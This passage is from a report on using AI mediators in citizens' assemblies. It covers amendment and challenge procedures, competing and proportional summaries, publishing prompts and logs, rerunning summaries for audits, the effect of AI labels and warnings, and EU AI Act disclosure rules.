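The right to edit the draft did not give members control over what the assembly could discuss. Jessica Rhodes, a member who worried about environmental harm from data centres, told KNKX that the facilitators had been dismissive when people raised it. Jillian Youngblood, whose organisation Civic Genius ran the assembly, said facilitators had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own recommendations outside the sessions, and the facilitators included them as a separate appendix after some negotiation.

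A right to append a minority text would work well against steering by an AI mediator, because dissenting members would not have to rely on the mediator to represent their objections fairly. Organisers should grant this right in the rules, so that members do not have to negotiate for it.

### Revising summaries in seven languages

The citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, used AI at an earlier stage. Its 40 members deliberated in seven languages, and at the end of the day each received an AI summary in their own language that facilitators had already reviewed. Chwalisz and colleagues, one of whom runs the company that supplied the tool, describe the summaries as a common starting point for members to reflect on and revise together.

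Under this arrangement, facilitators can catch errors that members would struggle to spot, such as a remark that the software has assigned to the wrong discussion, while members can catch errors that a facilitator would miss, because members know what they meant. Without such a summary, people who share no language could hardly work on the same material.

A facilitator who corrects a summary before members read it becomes a second mediator, and members can't judge the corrections unless they can see them. The facilitators also need to know enough languages between them to compare each summary with what people said.

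When a member changes a sentence in the Portuguese version, somebody has to make the same change in the other six. If the translations differ slightly, members may vote for different texts without knowing it. An assembly could name one language as authoritative and have a bilingual member read out the final wording in each of the others. It would also help to record how often facilitators and members change the summaries, because a lack of changes could mean either that the summaries are excellent or that the review has become a formality.

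### Challenging one clause at a time

Members of a large assembly can't all edit one document. Zaghouani proposes a procedure for such groups, in which participants challenge individual clauses. It works as follows:

1. A participant flags a clause that misrepresents what they said, attaches their original contribution and explains the problem in no more than 100 words.
2. The system writes two or three alternative versions of the clause, and the participant can choose one.
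3. If the dispute continues, it goes to a human facilitator. The target for reviewing a challenge is four hours.
4. A sample of participants, chosen at random, reviews the whole text, the organisers revise it, and everyone votes on the result, with a minimum turnout.

Facilitators can veto any output if they record their reasons. Participants have the weaker power to force reconsideration of a text if, for instance, 20% of those active ask for it.

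Each participant has a basic allowance of three challenges per round, to stop anyone from flooding the system. People with rarer viewpoints get more. Zaghouani offers an example formula: 3 + 2 × (1 − p), where p is the share of participants who hold the viewpoint. In his example, 12 of 200 participants want better access for disabled people, so p is 0.06 and the formula gives 4.88. For a viewpoint that 120 people share, it gives 3.8. If organisers round down, each of the 12 gets four challenges and each of the 120 gets three, so the smaller group has 48 challenges in total and the larger group has 360.

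In the example, the draft mentions "inclusive design" but omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles, the group's main point. One of the 12 participants challenges the clause and selects an alternative, all within one round and without a facilitator.

This would help the 12, who could not reach the 40 people needed to force reconsideration. But the AI would write the replacements for its own clause, and one participant would choose among them on behalf of 200. The final vote would then have to show whether the others agree, and it is an approval vote with the weaknesses already described.

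The procedure also covers only one kind of fault, a clause that misstates a participant's contribution. Participants have no obvious way to object when the draft omits a point, includes an idea that came from the mediator, or is accurate clause by clause but lopsided as a whole. A separate form for reporting omissions would close the most serious of these gaps.

Time would be a problem too. If all 200 participants used three challenges each in a round, one facilitator spending five minutes on each challenge would need 50 hours. Participants could also go home before their objections were answered. A procedure like this suits an online process over several weeks better than a weekend meeting. No assembly has yet tried the scheme, and Zaghouani warns that people with more time and digital skill may dominate the challenges despite the extra allowances.

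### Members who use amendments strategically

Participants who can change a draft can also manipulate it. The Habermas Machine's developers name good faith as a condition for using their system, and none of their seven evaluation experiments gave participants a reason to misrepresent their views.

A critique round could reward exaggeration. Suppose a mediator set its draft at the average of members' stated positions. The five members in the parking example average 50%. If the member who wants 70% writes as though she wanted 100%, the average rises to 56%, while the median stays at 50%.

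Tessler and colleagues (2026) note that counting rules that add up how strongly people feel are more open to overstatement than rules that count rankings, which is one argument for the ranked ballots their system uses. Ranked ballots protect only partly against this, however, because a critique affects the wording of the new drafts as well as the predicted votes. The revised statements also gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, so a member of the majority might gain by posing as a dissenter.

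Participants in those experiments wrote their critiques privately, which made such tactics hard for others to detect. In Snohomish County, everyone could read the feedback on the walls. Public critiques make exaggeration riskier, but they may also deter people with unpopular views from sharing them. Organisers could compromise by publishing critiques without names.

A veto can reward bluffing. If a draft needs unanimous approval and the fallback is 20%, a member who wants 30% will accept anything up to 40%, which is as far from his ideal as the fallback is. But if he claims to want only 25%, the drafter will think he would refuse anything above 30% and will offer 30%, the result he wanted. The more power a rule gives one person, the more that person gains by misleading the drafter.

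Participants can also limit a drafter's steering by bluffing. If the median member in the majority-rule example claims to want 35%, the drafter has to win over the member who wants 40%, so it can propose no more than 60%. The result is then 10 points away from what the median member actually wants, instead of 30.

Amendments can also cause a proposal to fail. Suppose an assembly of 29 needs 24 votes to adopt a text and has exactly 24. The five opponents join ten supporters to add a clause by simple majority. One supporter then rejects the amended text, which fails with 23 votes. Members can plan this more easily if they see the count as it comes in, as they could in Snohomish County, so organisers should hide the tally until voting closes.

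Requiring 80% support for amendments as well would stop the tactic, but any six members who liked a slant in the AI's draft could then prevent the other 23 from removing it. A better rule would let a simple majority amend the draft and then put both the original and the amended version to the final vote, with the same threshold for each.

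## Do several competing summaries weaken the mediator's influence?

When members see only one summary, they can mistake its framing for the group's own. Suppose an assembly has spent a day on a proposed bus lane, and the AI mediator's summary presents the lane mainly as a burden on drivers. Every sentence is accurate, so members may correct a detail and approve the summary without noticing that they talked for just as long about children's safety. A second summary that opened with safety would show them that the first framing was a choice. Competing summaries can expose faults that members overlook in a single one, if the summaries really differ.

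### What a second draft changes

In the parking example, the five members want to give buses between 30% and 70% of the revenue, in steps of ten points, and a drafter can get 80% through a yes-or-no vote against the current 20%. If someone else offers a draft at 35%, the median member, who wants 50%, picks it because it is 15 points from her preference, while 80% is 30 points away. The members who want 30% and 40% also pick it, so 35% wins by three votes to two, and the outcome is half as far from what the median member wants.

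A rival draft also limits what the drafter can propose. If the drafter expects a rival draft at 35%, its own draft must be within 15 points of the median member's preference to win, so it can propose no more than about 65%.

If one model writes both drafts and they come out at 80% and 78%, the median member chooses 78%, which is two points closer to her preference. In this example, the draft closest to her preference beats every other draft in a head-to-head vote, so twenty drafts spread between 70% and 90% would protect her less than the single rival at 35%.

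The mediator's influence also depends on how votes are counted. Suppose five members each vote for one of four drafts, which propose 30%, 40%, 41% and 78%. The three lowest drafts get one vote each and 78% wins with two, although three of the five members prefer 41% to 78%. With ranked ballots, 41% would win. A mediator that wrote all the drafts could split the vote this way on purpose, so organisers who offer several drafts should let members rank them.

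### Who writes the alternatives

Rival drafts can come from at least five sources, and they differ in how much they share with the mediator's own draft.

| Source of the rival draft | What it shares with the mediator's draft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample from the same model | Model, prompt and notes | Drafts may differ only in wording |
| A different AI model | Prompt and notes, and probably much of the training text | Models can have the same bias |
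| The same model, with prompts written by opposing sides | Model and notes | Both sides may ignore a third position |
| A human drafter | Notes | Slower, and the person has preferences too |
| Dissenting members who write a minority statement | Nothing, if they write it themselves | Depends on members who notice a problem and have time to write |

Competing summaries can share the same omissions when their drafters work from the same notes. If an AI has already summarised each table's discussion and left out a concern about noise, every drafter who works from those summaries will leave it out too. Rival drafters therefore need the participants' original contributions.

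Switching to a different model may achieve little. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, all 18 models represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides a second hint from a public website where AI agents write opinions and vote on behalf of absent users. The study measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means that software detects no difference in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions from the site's own agents, which run on a single Google model, and 0.747 for opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. But Low and colleagues did not know which models the outside agents used, and they measured individual opinions rather than summaries.

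Different prompts can make one model write very different drafts. Low and colleagues had a model read all the agents' opinions and write a single statement, and in one version they told it to be specific. Two AI judges scored how close each statement came to a policy that an official could carry out. The instruction raised the score from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5 with one judge and from 1.4 to 2.9 with the other. Prompts written by the two sides of a dispute should therefore produce texts that differ in substance, but both would keep any fault in the model that neither prompt addresses.

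The same judges disagreed about which statement represented people better. OpenAI's judge rated the specific statement as more representative than the ordinary one for 26% of agents, while Anthropic's did so for 87%. Organisers who asked an AI to choose between rival drafts could get opposite answers depending on which AI they used.

Another comparison in the study favours spreading authorship among participants. On the live site, agents write candidate statements for their users and then rank all the candidates. The winners beat a single model's statement for 62% of agents according to one AI judge and 93% according to the other. When one model instead wrote 15 deliberately varied candidates for the agents to rank, the winner beat that same statement for only 24% and 36% of agents, respectively. These results are only suggestive, because they cover ten deliberations and rely on the AI judges'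 guesses about what users would think, and the live site's statements had weeks to develop.

A human may be a better choice to write a competing summary than the AI's speed suggests. The Habermas Machine's lead over untrained human mediators was modest. Tessler and colleagues report that the humans took several minutes to write a statement and the AI took seconds, but a few minutes is little time in a process that takes several weekends. To avoid anchoring, the human should write before reading the AI's draft.

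Offering several options can even increase a mediator's influence when they all come from that one mediator. In the charity study, for example, a facilitator offered three splits and a participant simply picked one.

### The drafts nobody sees

The Habermas Machine offers less competition than it appears to, because participants rank only a few of the many candidate statements it writes. According to Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, the system writes 64 drafts in four sets of 16. A simulated election picks one draft from each set, and participants rank the four winners, so nobody reads the other 60 drafts.

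The same generative model wrote all four finalists, and the same reward model selected them by predicting which drafts one group of five people would accept most readily. This filter is likely to remove drafts with a quite different framing.

Organisers could publish every draft, but 64 drafts at the experiments' average length of 126 words come to about 8,000 words for one question. A shorter option is to show participants the four finalists and one discarded draft that the system predicts a sizeable minority would rank first. Tessler and colleagues would like the pool of candidates to mirror the spread of opinion in the group, and suggest that the method they used to detect slant in individual statements could also measure it in the pool.

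The rule that picks the winner can also hurt minorities. Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else, and propose a condition that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, the proportional veto core. Among *n* participants, a group *T* blocks a draft *a* if the drafts that all its members prefer to *a* make up more than 1 − |*T*|/*n* of the pool, where |*T*| is the number of people in the group. The winner must be a draft that no group blocks.

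With ten participants and 20 drafts, three people can block a draft if all three prefer the same 15 others to it, because 15 is more than 70% of 20. Six people need to agree on only nine drafts they prefer. One person needs 19, so she can block only her last choice. This gives minorities power in proportion to their size, unlike the single-member veto discussed earlier, which lets one person stop everything.

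The condition protects people only relative to the drafts in the pool. If all 20 drafts give buses between 70% and 90%, a minority can move the result only within that range. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the pool has to be acceptable to participants, and they propose, among other options, having a model write each draft from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen member of the population. In their simulations, which used preferences generated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose drafts that sizeable groups would have blocked.

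### Slates that represent groups in proportion

Every method described so far produces a single text, and some critics doubt that a group should be looking for one. Zaghouani cites Volpe's (2025) argument that Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for the most agreeable statement may work against deliberation. The alternative is a slate of statements, which can include ones that contradict each other.

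*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines a language model with a rule for choosing the slate of statements. The model writes statements and predicts how each participant would rate them. The rule has to satisfy balanced justified representation, which means that no group that is large enough and agrees closely enough is left unrepresented.

To state it exactly, let n be the number of participants and k the number of statements on the slate. Write u_i(α) for participant i's rating of statement α. The process matches every participant to one statement on the slate, written ω(i), and each statement gets n/k participants, rounded up or down. The slate meets the condition if such a matching exists and there is no group S, statement α and rating ϑ for which all of the following hold:

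- |S| ≥ n/k, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement
- u_i(α) ≥ ϑ for everyone in S, so they all rate α at least that highly
- u_i(ω(i)) < ϑ for everyone in S, so they all rate their own matched statement lower

Here α can be any statement, including one the AI never wrote, so the guarantee is much stronger than a guarantee of a fair choice among the AI's own drafts.

Of the 40 people who discussed the bus lane, 28 were for it and 12 against. A slate of four statements matches ten people to each statement. Suppose all four statements support the lane, and all 12 opponents rate them 2 or lower but would give "don't build the lane" the top rating of 6. The slate fails because more than ten people prefer the same missing statement. If a statement against the lane replaces one of the four, ten opponents can be matched to it. The other two are still matched to a statement they dislike,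 but two people are too few to have a claim.

With a slate of three, a group needs at least 14 people to be entitled to representation, so the 12 opponents no longer qualify. The number of statements therefore determines which minorities are entitled to it. Organisers should fix that number before anyone knows how opinion divides, because otherwise they could exclude an inconvenient group by shortening the slate.

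Fish and colleagues prove that a simple procedure always meets the condition if the AI's answers are perfect:

1. The AI finds the statement that n/k people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. The process matches that statement to the n/k people who like it best and sets them aside.
3. The AI repeats the search among the remaining people until the slate is full.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) contrasts proportionality with coverage, another way to define a representative slate. Coverage requires that as many people as possible approve of at least one statement. In the bus lane case, one statement for the lane and one against it could cover all 40 people without showing which side was larger.

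### The test with people

Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on abortion policy in August 2024. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views at length and rate five sample statements, and their system turned the answers into a slate of five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but support for allowing it in cases of special hardship. The researchers also had GPT-4o, the model inside their system, write a slate directly from the same answers.

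A new sample of 100 people then rated all ten statements on how well each captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

| Ratings of matched statements | Slate from the procedure | Slate written directly by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
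| "Exceptionally" captured | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" captured | 30 people | 28 people |
| Below "well" | 1 person | 3 people |
| Largest group that preferred a statement from the other slate | 5 people | 9 people |

The last row counts a group only if, for some single rating, every member rated the other slate's statement at least that high and their own matched statement lower. A group would have needed 20 people to break the guarantee. Both slates pass, but each was tested against only five alternatives, while the guarantee covers every possible statement.

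The results show that five statements can represent most people well on a question that divides the country. They are weak evidence for the procedure itself, because 84 people rated their match "excellently" or better against 78 for the plain GPT-4o slate, and a gap of six could be chance. The matching also raises the scores of both slates, since it gives people the statements they rated highly. Nobody in the test had to decide anything, so it can't show whether people who read a slate are harder to steer than people who read one summary.

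### When the AI's predictions are wrong

The proof assumes that the AI predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best possible statement, and neither is true. When Fish and colleagues hid one of each person's five sample ratings and had GPT-4o predict it, the prediction was off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. The model put two differing ratings in the correct order 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is a good result, but people had first written for a median of 26 minutes about a subject many of them had considered before. If an assembly member had made only three remarks on a topic, the model would have much less text to work from.

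Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how the guarantee weakens as the errors grow, in a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*. Suppose a predicted rating can be wrong by up to β points, and each statement the AI finds attracts at least a share γ of the supporters that the best one would. A group then has a guaranteed claim only if it has at least 1/γ times n/k members. Even then, the slate fails only if every member rates their match more than 2β points below the missing statement.

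If β is 1 and γ is 0.8 in the bus lane example, a group now needs 12.5 people when there are four statements, so the 12 opponents lose their claim. Anyone in a larger group could still receive a statement two points worse than the one they wanted. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no procedure could remove the 2β allowance while the predictions remain that imprecise.

Their own tests raise a more basic worry, because a model can evidently write a plausible range of opinion without consulting the people it is meant to describe. They ran an improved system on patients' reviews of medicines and on residents' ideas for the city of Bowling Green, and it beat four simpler methods. In one of these, GPT-4o wrote a slate given only the topic and the word limit. On reviews of an obesity drug, that slate received an average predicted rating of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 6, not far below the 3.39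 of the full system, which was given all 80 reviews. Each statement on a slate therefore needs provenance as much as a single summary does.

GPT-4o, not patients or residents, supplied the ratings in those tests. When the researchers asked it in two ways to predict the same people's ratings, the two sets of predictions correlated only weakly.

Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on the AI's predictions. Participants vote on the AI's slate together with statements they wrote, and the group adopts the slate only if no participant's statement breaks the guarantee. If the 12 opponents all rated a fellow member's statement at 6 and the slate statements matched to them lower, the slate would fail. The organisers could then run the process again or choose a slate from the statements people had already rated. With 40 people and a slate of four, each person rates 44 statements, which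 takes 11 minutes at 15 seconds each. With 150 people it takes nearly 40 minutes.

This check limits steering better than anything else in the proposal, because a slanted model can't hide a view that at least n/k participants hold and one of them has written down. It doesn't protect smaller groups, and it can't reveal a framing that no participant wrote down.

### Minority statements

Letting dissenters publish their own text beside the recommendation is a simpler form of competition, provided that nobody uses the AI to shorten or polish it.

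Whether minority statements work depends on the rules for filing them. Under Snohomish County's 80% threshold, at most five of 29 voters (17%) can oppose an adopted text, so a rule that reserved minority statements for groups of at least 20% would never apply. Where the approval threshold is high, requiring only two or three signatures makes more sense.

A statement that members write after the vote informs the government but can't affect the decision. A statement they read before the vote, next to the main draft, competes with that draft and may persuade some of them. Readers of the main text could easily miss a statement placed in a separate appendix, like Snohomish County's.

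How much space a minority should get is disputed. Boehmer and colleagues imagine nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. They consider a slate with two statements of equal length "highly misleading" and would give the nine people 90% of the words. Proportional space suits a slate meant to describe opinion. For members who still have to decide, it works better to give each side equal space with a count beside it, as suggested earlier for quotations.

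Minority statements do not help people who disagree but stay quiet. Writing one takes confidence and, if it must be done outside the sessions, spare time. Organisers could offer dissenters a human assistant and an hour in the programme to write.

### Do rival texts change what people conclude?

The Habermas Machine experiments don't show whether competing summaries weaken the mediator's influence, because every participant ranked several drafts and there was no comparison group with only one. Research on framing, the effect of describing the same choice in different terms, comes closer to answering the question. The political scientist James Druckman reported in 2004 that framing effects shrank, and often disappeared, when people also saw the opposing frame or discussed the problem with people who had read it. Dennis Chong and Druckman found in 2007 that competition between frames changed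 their influence but did not remove it, and that a frame's strength mattered more than how often people encountered it.

If that holds for summaries, a well-argued slanted draft could still beat a weak, hurried alternative, and extra drafts that repeat one framing would add little to that framing's influence. However, participants in these studies read short texts written by researchers and did not have to agree on wording together over several weekends.

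Deliberative polls already present competing arguments in their briefing materials. If an organiser has an AI write those materials, advocates for each side could supply separate prompts or write their own sections. Small groups could also choose between two merged versions of a question for the expert panel.

### The cost in time and reading

Each 15-minute round with the Habermas Machine gave participants eight statements to rank, four initial and four revised, as *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes. At 126 words each, the statements total about 1,000 words, or about four minutes of reading at 240 words a minute.

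Competing summaries take an assembly much longer to read and discuss. Three drafts for each of fifty proposals would come to 18,900 words, or nearly 80 minutes of silent reading, compared with 26 minutes for one draft per proposal. Discussing each draft for five minutes would take 12 and a half hours, compared with just over four. Tired members might skim all three versions, and then comparing them would not protect against the mediator's influence.

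Organisers can reduce this burden by commissioning rival drafts only for contested proposals, such as those that a quarter of members oppose in a first show of hands. That would miss a proposal that looks uncontroversial because the summary left out the objection, so it would be sensible to add a few others at random. Boehmer and colleagues instead limit the total length of the slate. In their tests, all the statements together had to fit into about 160 words, which is short enough to read easily but leaves little room for detail, at about two words for each of the 80 patients.

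Optional alternative drafts are easy to provide but may go unread. On the site Low and colleagues studied, users could correct the opinions their agents had submitted, and a weekly email prompted them to look, but only 8 of 91 users had ever changed one. Assembly members are more engaged than people who delegate their part to software, but organisers who want members to compare drafts should put the drafts on the same ballot.

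## What does publishing the prompts reveal?

Rival drafts can show members that a summary could be framed differently, but not why the mediator framed it as it did. To find out, people need to see how the organiser set the mediator up. The system prompt is the easiest part to publish, and it can expose an organiser who told the mediator to favour one side. Much of the steering described in this report needs no such instruction, so organisers have to publish more if they want outsiders to detect it.

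### What organisers can disclose

| What the organiser discloses | Who could use it | Steering it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| That an AI is moderating, summarising or drafting | Members, who may read the text more critically | None by itself |
| The model and its dated version | Researchers who test models for bias | A lean that others have already found in that model |
| The system prompt and any other instructions | Anyone who can read, including campaigners and journalists | An instruction to favour, stress or omit something |
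| Settings, such as how much randomness the model uses | Technical auditors | None by itself, but a rerun needs them |
| Discarded drafts | Members and campaigners on each side | Choosing the most convenient of several drafts |
| Full logs of what went into the model and what came out | Auditors with time, skill and permission to read what members said | Uneven treatment of participants, or a prompt that differs from the published one |

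An organiser can steer with a neutral prompt by running it repeatedly and choosing the summary they prefer. If one in ten of the AI's summaries of the bus lane debate plays down the opposition, an organiser who runs the prompt 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one that does. Because the prompt is fair and the summary is a genuine output, readers could detect the selection only by seeing the other 19 drafts.

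The system prompt may also be only part of the instructions. In the charity study by Parisi and colleagues, the facilitators filled in a structured form before each possible message. The form's field descriptions contained further rules, such as to speak rarely and to stay silent if unsure. If the researchers had published only the system prompt, readers would have missed most of the rules about when to speak.

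If instructions are published in advance, participants can write to suit them. For example, if the mediator's instructions are to give extra room to safety concerns, people on both sides will start describing their objections as safety concerns. Publishing after the final vote avoids this, but then members can't object to an instruction while it affects them. For an assembly, early publication seems better, because a prompt that rewards certain words is a fault in the process and members should have the chance to get it changed.

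### Reading the charity prompts

Parisi and colleagues printed the facilitators' prompts in an appendix, so anyone can check whether a careful reader would have predicted the shift away from the Global Fund for Women. Neither prompt in the second experiment names a charity or asks for a particular outcome.

The Global Fund for Women's allocation fell with the summarising facilitator, although a line in that facilitator's prompt might have led a reader to expect a rise. The line is a sample reply, "it seems like everyone wants to help people over planet", and the fund is one of the five charities, out of nine, that help people. The other four protect animals or the environment. The allocation fell further with the problem-spotting facilitator, whose prompt has no such line.

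The evidence for the shift is uncertain, and if it was a statistical accident, there was nothing for a reader to foresee. The first experiment supports a similar point without relying on the shift. Three models received the same one-sentence prompt and behaved very differently. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 2.0 messages totaling 226 words per discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 6.1 messages totaling 539 words, and GPT-5 mini averaged 5.1 messages totaling 579 words. A reader who saw the prompt but not the model's name could not have known whether the AI would comment occasionally or often.

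The study's logs could reveal more than its prompts. Before each possible message, the problem-spotting facilitator recorded which problem it had detected, if any. It recorded hasty or unexplained agreement 636 times, and in 525 of those cases it chose to check whether the group really agreed. Counting these checks by charity could show whether the facilitator questioned money for women's organisations more often than money for orphans. The recorded reasons are the model's own account and may not explain why it acted, but its messages show what it asked.

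### Bias that nobody wrote down

During training, a language model acquires tendencies from the text it learns from and from people's ratings of its answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, cite several studies that found a left-wing slant in what models write about US politics. A slant like that does not appear in any prompt. An instruction to be neutral may not remove it either, because training also shapes what the model treats as neutral.

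Shutaro Aoyama designed his company's Cartographer app so that outsiders can inspect and audit its system prompts and its rules for generating questions. But in his blog essay *People Don’t Know What They Want*, he writes, "Transparency addresses intentional bias; it doesn't solve emergent framing effects." He means effects that arise from thousands of small choices in a session, such as which follow-up question comes first or which of a person's five concerns becomes the main one. His view that inspection is not enough is more credible because he has a commercial interest in persuading people that it is.

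Aoyama's account of a meeting in Ota, a city north of Tokyo, illustrates such a choice. Before twenty residents met to discuss childcare support, each answered about 15 questions from the AI on a phone. In one of his examples, a person supports free school lunches but has doubts about their quality. The AI asks them to choose between free lunches at the current quality and a small charge for better food.

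That question turns a vague worry into a trade-off between price and quality. The AI could first have asked whether quality had really fallen. At the meeting, the human facilitator asked this when a woman said the lunches had clearly got worse, and she replied that it was only an impression. An auditor might find a rule telling the AI to ask about tensions in people's views and approve of it, without being able to tell which tension the AI would pick.

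Aoyama therefore also restricts what the AI may do. An earlier version offered to draft people's proposals, and users loved it, but the current version leaves the final wording to the participant.

Disclosure works much better for fixed rules than for prompts. Chwalisz and colleagues write that Stanford's platform for deliberative polls gives everyone in a small group the same speaking time and makes them stop when it runs out. They object that some people need longer to make a point and that quiet members may prefer to listen first and speak late. Anyone who has read the rule can debate it on these grounds, because the software applies it the same way every time. A poll organiser can publish such rules in full, and would need logs only for the moderation that a language model handles.

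### Rerunning a summary from the logs

With complete logs, an outsider can give the same notes to the same model and compare the result with the summary that members saw. The logs must contain the exact text the model received, in its original order, along with all the instructions, the dated model version and the settings. Temperature, an important setting, controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Parisi and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, at which the same input produces a different text almost every time.

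The outsider therefore needs many reruns, because a single one proves little. Suppose members at all 15 tables complained about noise from the bus lane, but the summaries for four tables left it out. The outsider reruns each summary 100 times and finds that about 5% of the new versions omit the noise. If the organiser had simply used the first summary for each table, the chance of four or more omissions would be about 0.5%. Something other than the published set-up, such as a hidden instruction or a choice among several drafts, probably produced those summaries.

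Rerunning cannot detect a lean in the model itself, because every rerun will have the same lean. If 95 of 100 new versions also leave out the noise, the organiser followed the published procedure and the procedure is at fault. To look for a lean, the outsider can change the notes. In the earlier example, 28 people supported the bus lane and 12 opposed it. The outsider could write a second set of notes with 12 supporters and 28 opponents, and check whether the model gives the 12 as much space when they are supporters as when they are opponents. A small difference would not mean much, because arguments on two sides are rarely of equal quality.

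This works for summaries and drafts because their inputs are fixed before the AI starts writing. An AI moderator's inputs, however, depend partly on its own earlier messages. An auditor can replay a discussion up to any point and see what else the AI might have said next, but nobody can know how participants would have answered.

The most common obstacle for an auditor is likely to be the model. Most organisers will use one that runs on a vendor's computers, which the vendor can update or withdraw. A general product name may refer to a different version by the time an auditor tries it. Parisi and colleagues guarded against this by recording dated versions, such as the Gemini 2.5 Flash of 17 June 2025, but a date helps only while the vendor still offers that version. If members complain about a summary a year later, the model that wrote it may no longer be available outside the company.

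An organiser can avoid the problem by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and storing a copy with the logs. Another reason to consider this, according to Chwalisz and colleagues, is that a political dispute or a price rise could cut an assembly off from a foreign vendor's model. They point to publicly backed projects such as Spain's ALIA, but concede that the results might not be as good at first. An organiser may therefore have to accept somewhat weaker summaries to be able to check them later.

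### Do labels and warnings protect people?

If knowing about an AI's influence were enough for people to resist it, a simple notice would provide much of the protection of a log. Recent experiments on several kinds of notice have had mixed results.

A label that says only that AI wrote a message seems to do little to make the message less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support rose by almost exactly the same amount with the AI label as with no label, and the margin of error rules out the label reducing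 the effect by more than about 1.7 points. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The data are from July 2024, and people may react differently now that they know AI better.

Warnings that the AI may be slanted have had more effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political issues with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a short warning that such systems can have hidden motives and may present information selectively. The researchers estimate that warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%. When the results are pooled in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced the average shift by 2.1 points from 8.4, or about a quarter. People's views shifted by very different amounts on different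 issues, so the size of the reduction depends on the averaging method. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, which is close to showing them an incriminating prompt. This extra detail made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. The warnings reduced the shift by 3.5 points with it and by 3.2 without it. The experiment had only 1,216 participants across three conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the extra detail.

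Publishing prompts would not reveal a bias that a model acquired in training. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a warning about such a bias. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to talk each of 2,144 participants out of a mistaken belief about economics, for instance that tax cuts pay for themselves. A message that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, with details about the company's founder and a photograph of him with a politician from that party, made the conversation 28% less persuasive. People who saw the message also wrote more and argued more.

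The same experiment shows how a warning can do harm. ChatGPT was arguing for the position most academic economists hold, and the share of participants who gave up their mistaken belief fell from 34% to 22% after the warning. An organiser who warned members about a biased mediator could likewise lead them to dismiss a fair summary.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that telling people about an AI's bias, before or after they wrote with it, did not reduce its effect on their attitudes. The experiments involved 2,582 people, some of whom wrote about a social issue with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and most did not notice the bias. The AI had more influence when people wrote with it than when they read its suggestions as ordinary text.

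The results may differ because people who know a chatbot is trying to persuade them have something to argue against, while people who accept a suggested phrase make it part of their own text. Assembly members who revise an AI's draft are more like the second group. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in topic, model and the wording of the warning.

None of these settings is much like an assembly. Participants were alone at a screen, with no other members to question what the AI wrote. The AI always favoured a side. An assembly's mediator is supposed to be neutral, and any lean it has is likely to be weaker and harder to describe in a warning. The charity study is closer in this respect. Its participants knew when an AI was present, and the allocations still appear to have shifted, but the study had no comparison group that was unaware of the AI.

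The experiments also measured how well the average person resists influence after reading a notice. A published prompt can protect an assembly even if it does not change the average reader. If one member or journalist finds an instruction to play down objections and tells the assembly, all its members can act on it. Organisers therefore have a good reason to publish prompts even if most members never read them.

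### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure about AI systems and, under the timetable adopted in 2024, applies from 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it.

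An automated moderator that speaks to participants in a deliberative poll would fall under the first of these duties. A tool that summarises table notes for facilitators may not, since members never interact with it. The duty to disclose AI-written public text does not apply if people have reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. An assembly's final report would often qualify for this exception, even if an AI had drafted every recommendation.

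Article 50 requires only the notice in the first row of the table above, a kind of notice that made no measurable difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. It does not require anyone to publish prompts, model versions, settings, discarded drafts or logs. A public body that commissions an assembly and wants these published must require it in its contract with the organiser and the vendor, before the vendor chooses a model that nobody can rerun later.

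## Who can check the mediator from outside?

Logs and discarded drafts protect an assembly only if somebody outside the organising team reads them. Assemblies and deliberative polls already bring in outsiders to guard against biased organisers, but those arrangements are designed for human moderators and summarisers. To check an AI mediator, outsiders need more access, more technical skill and a clearer idea of what good mediation is.

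### Existing checks on organisers

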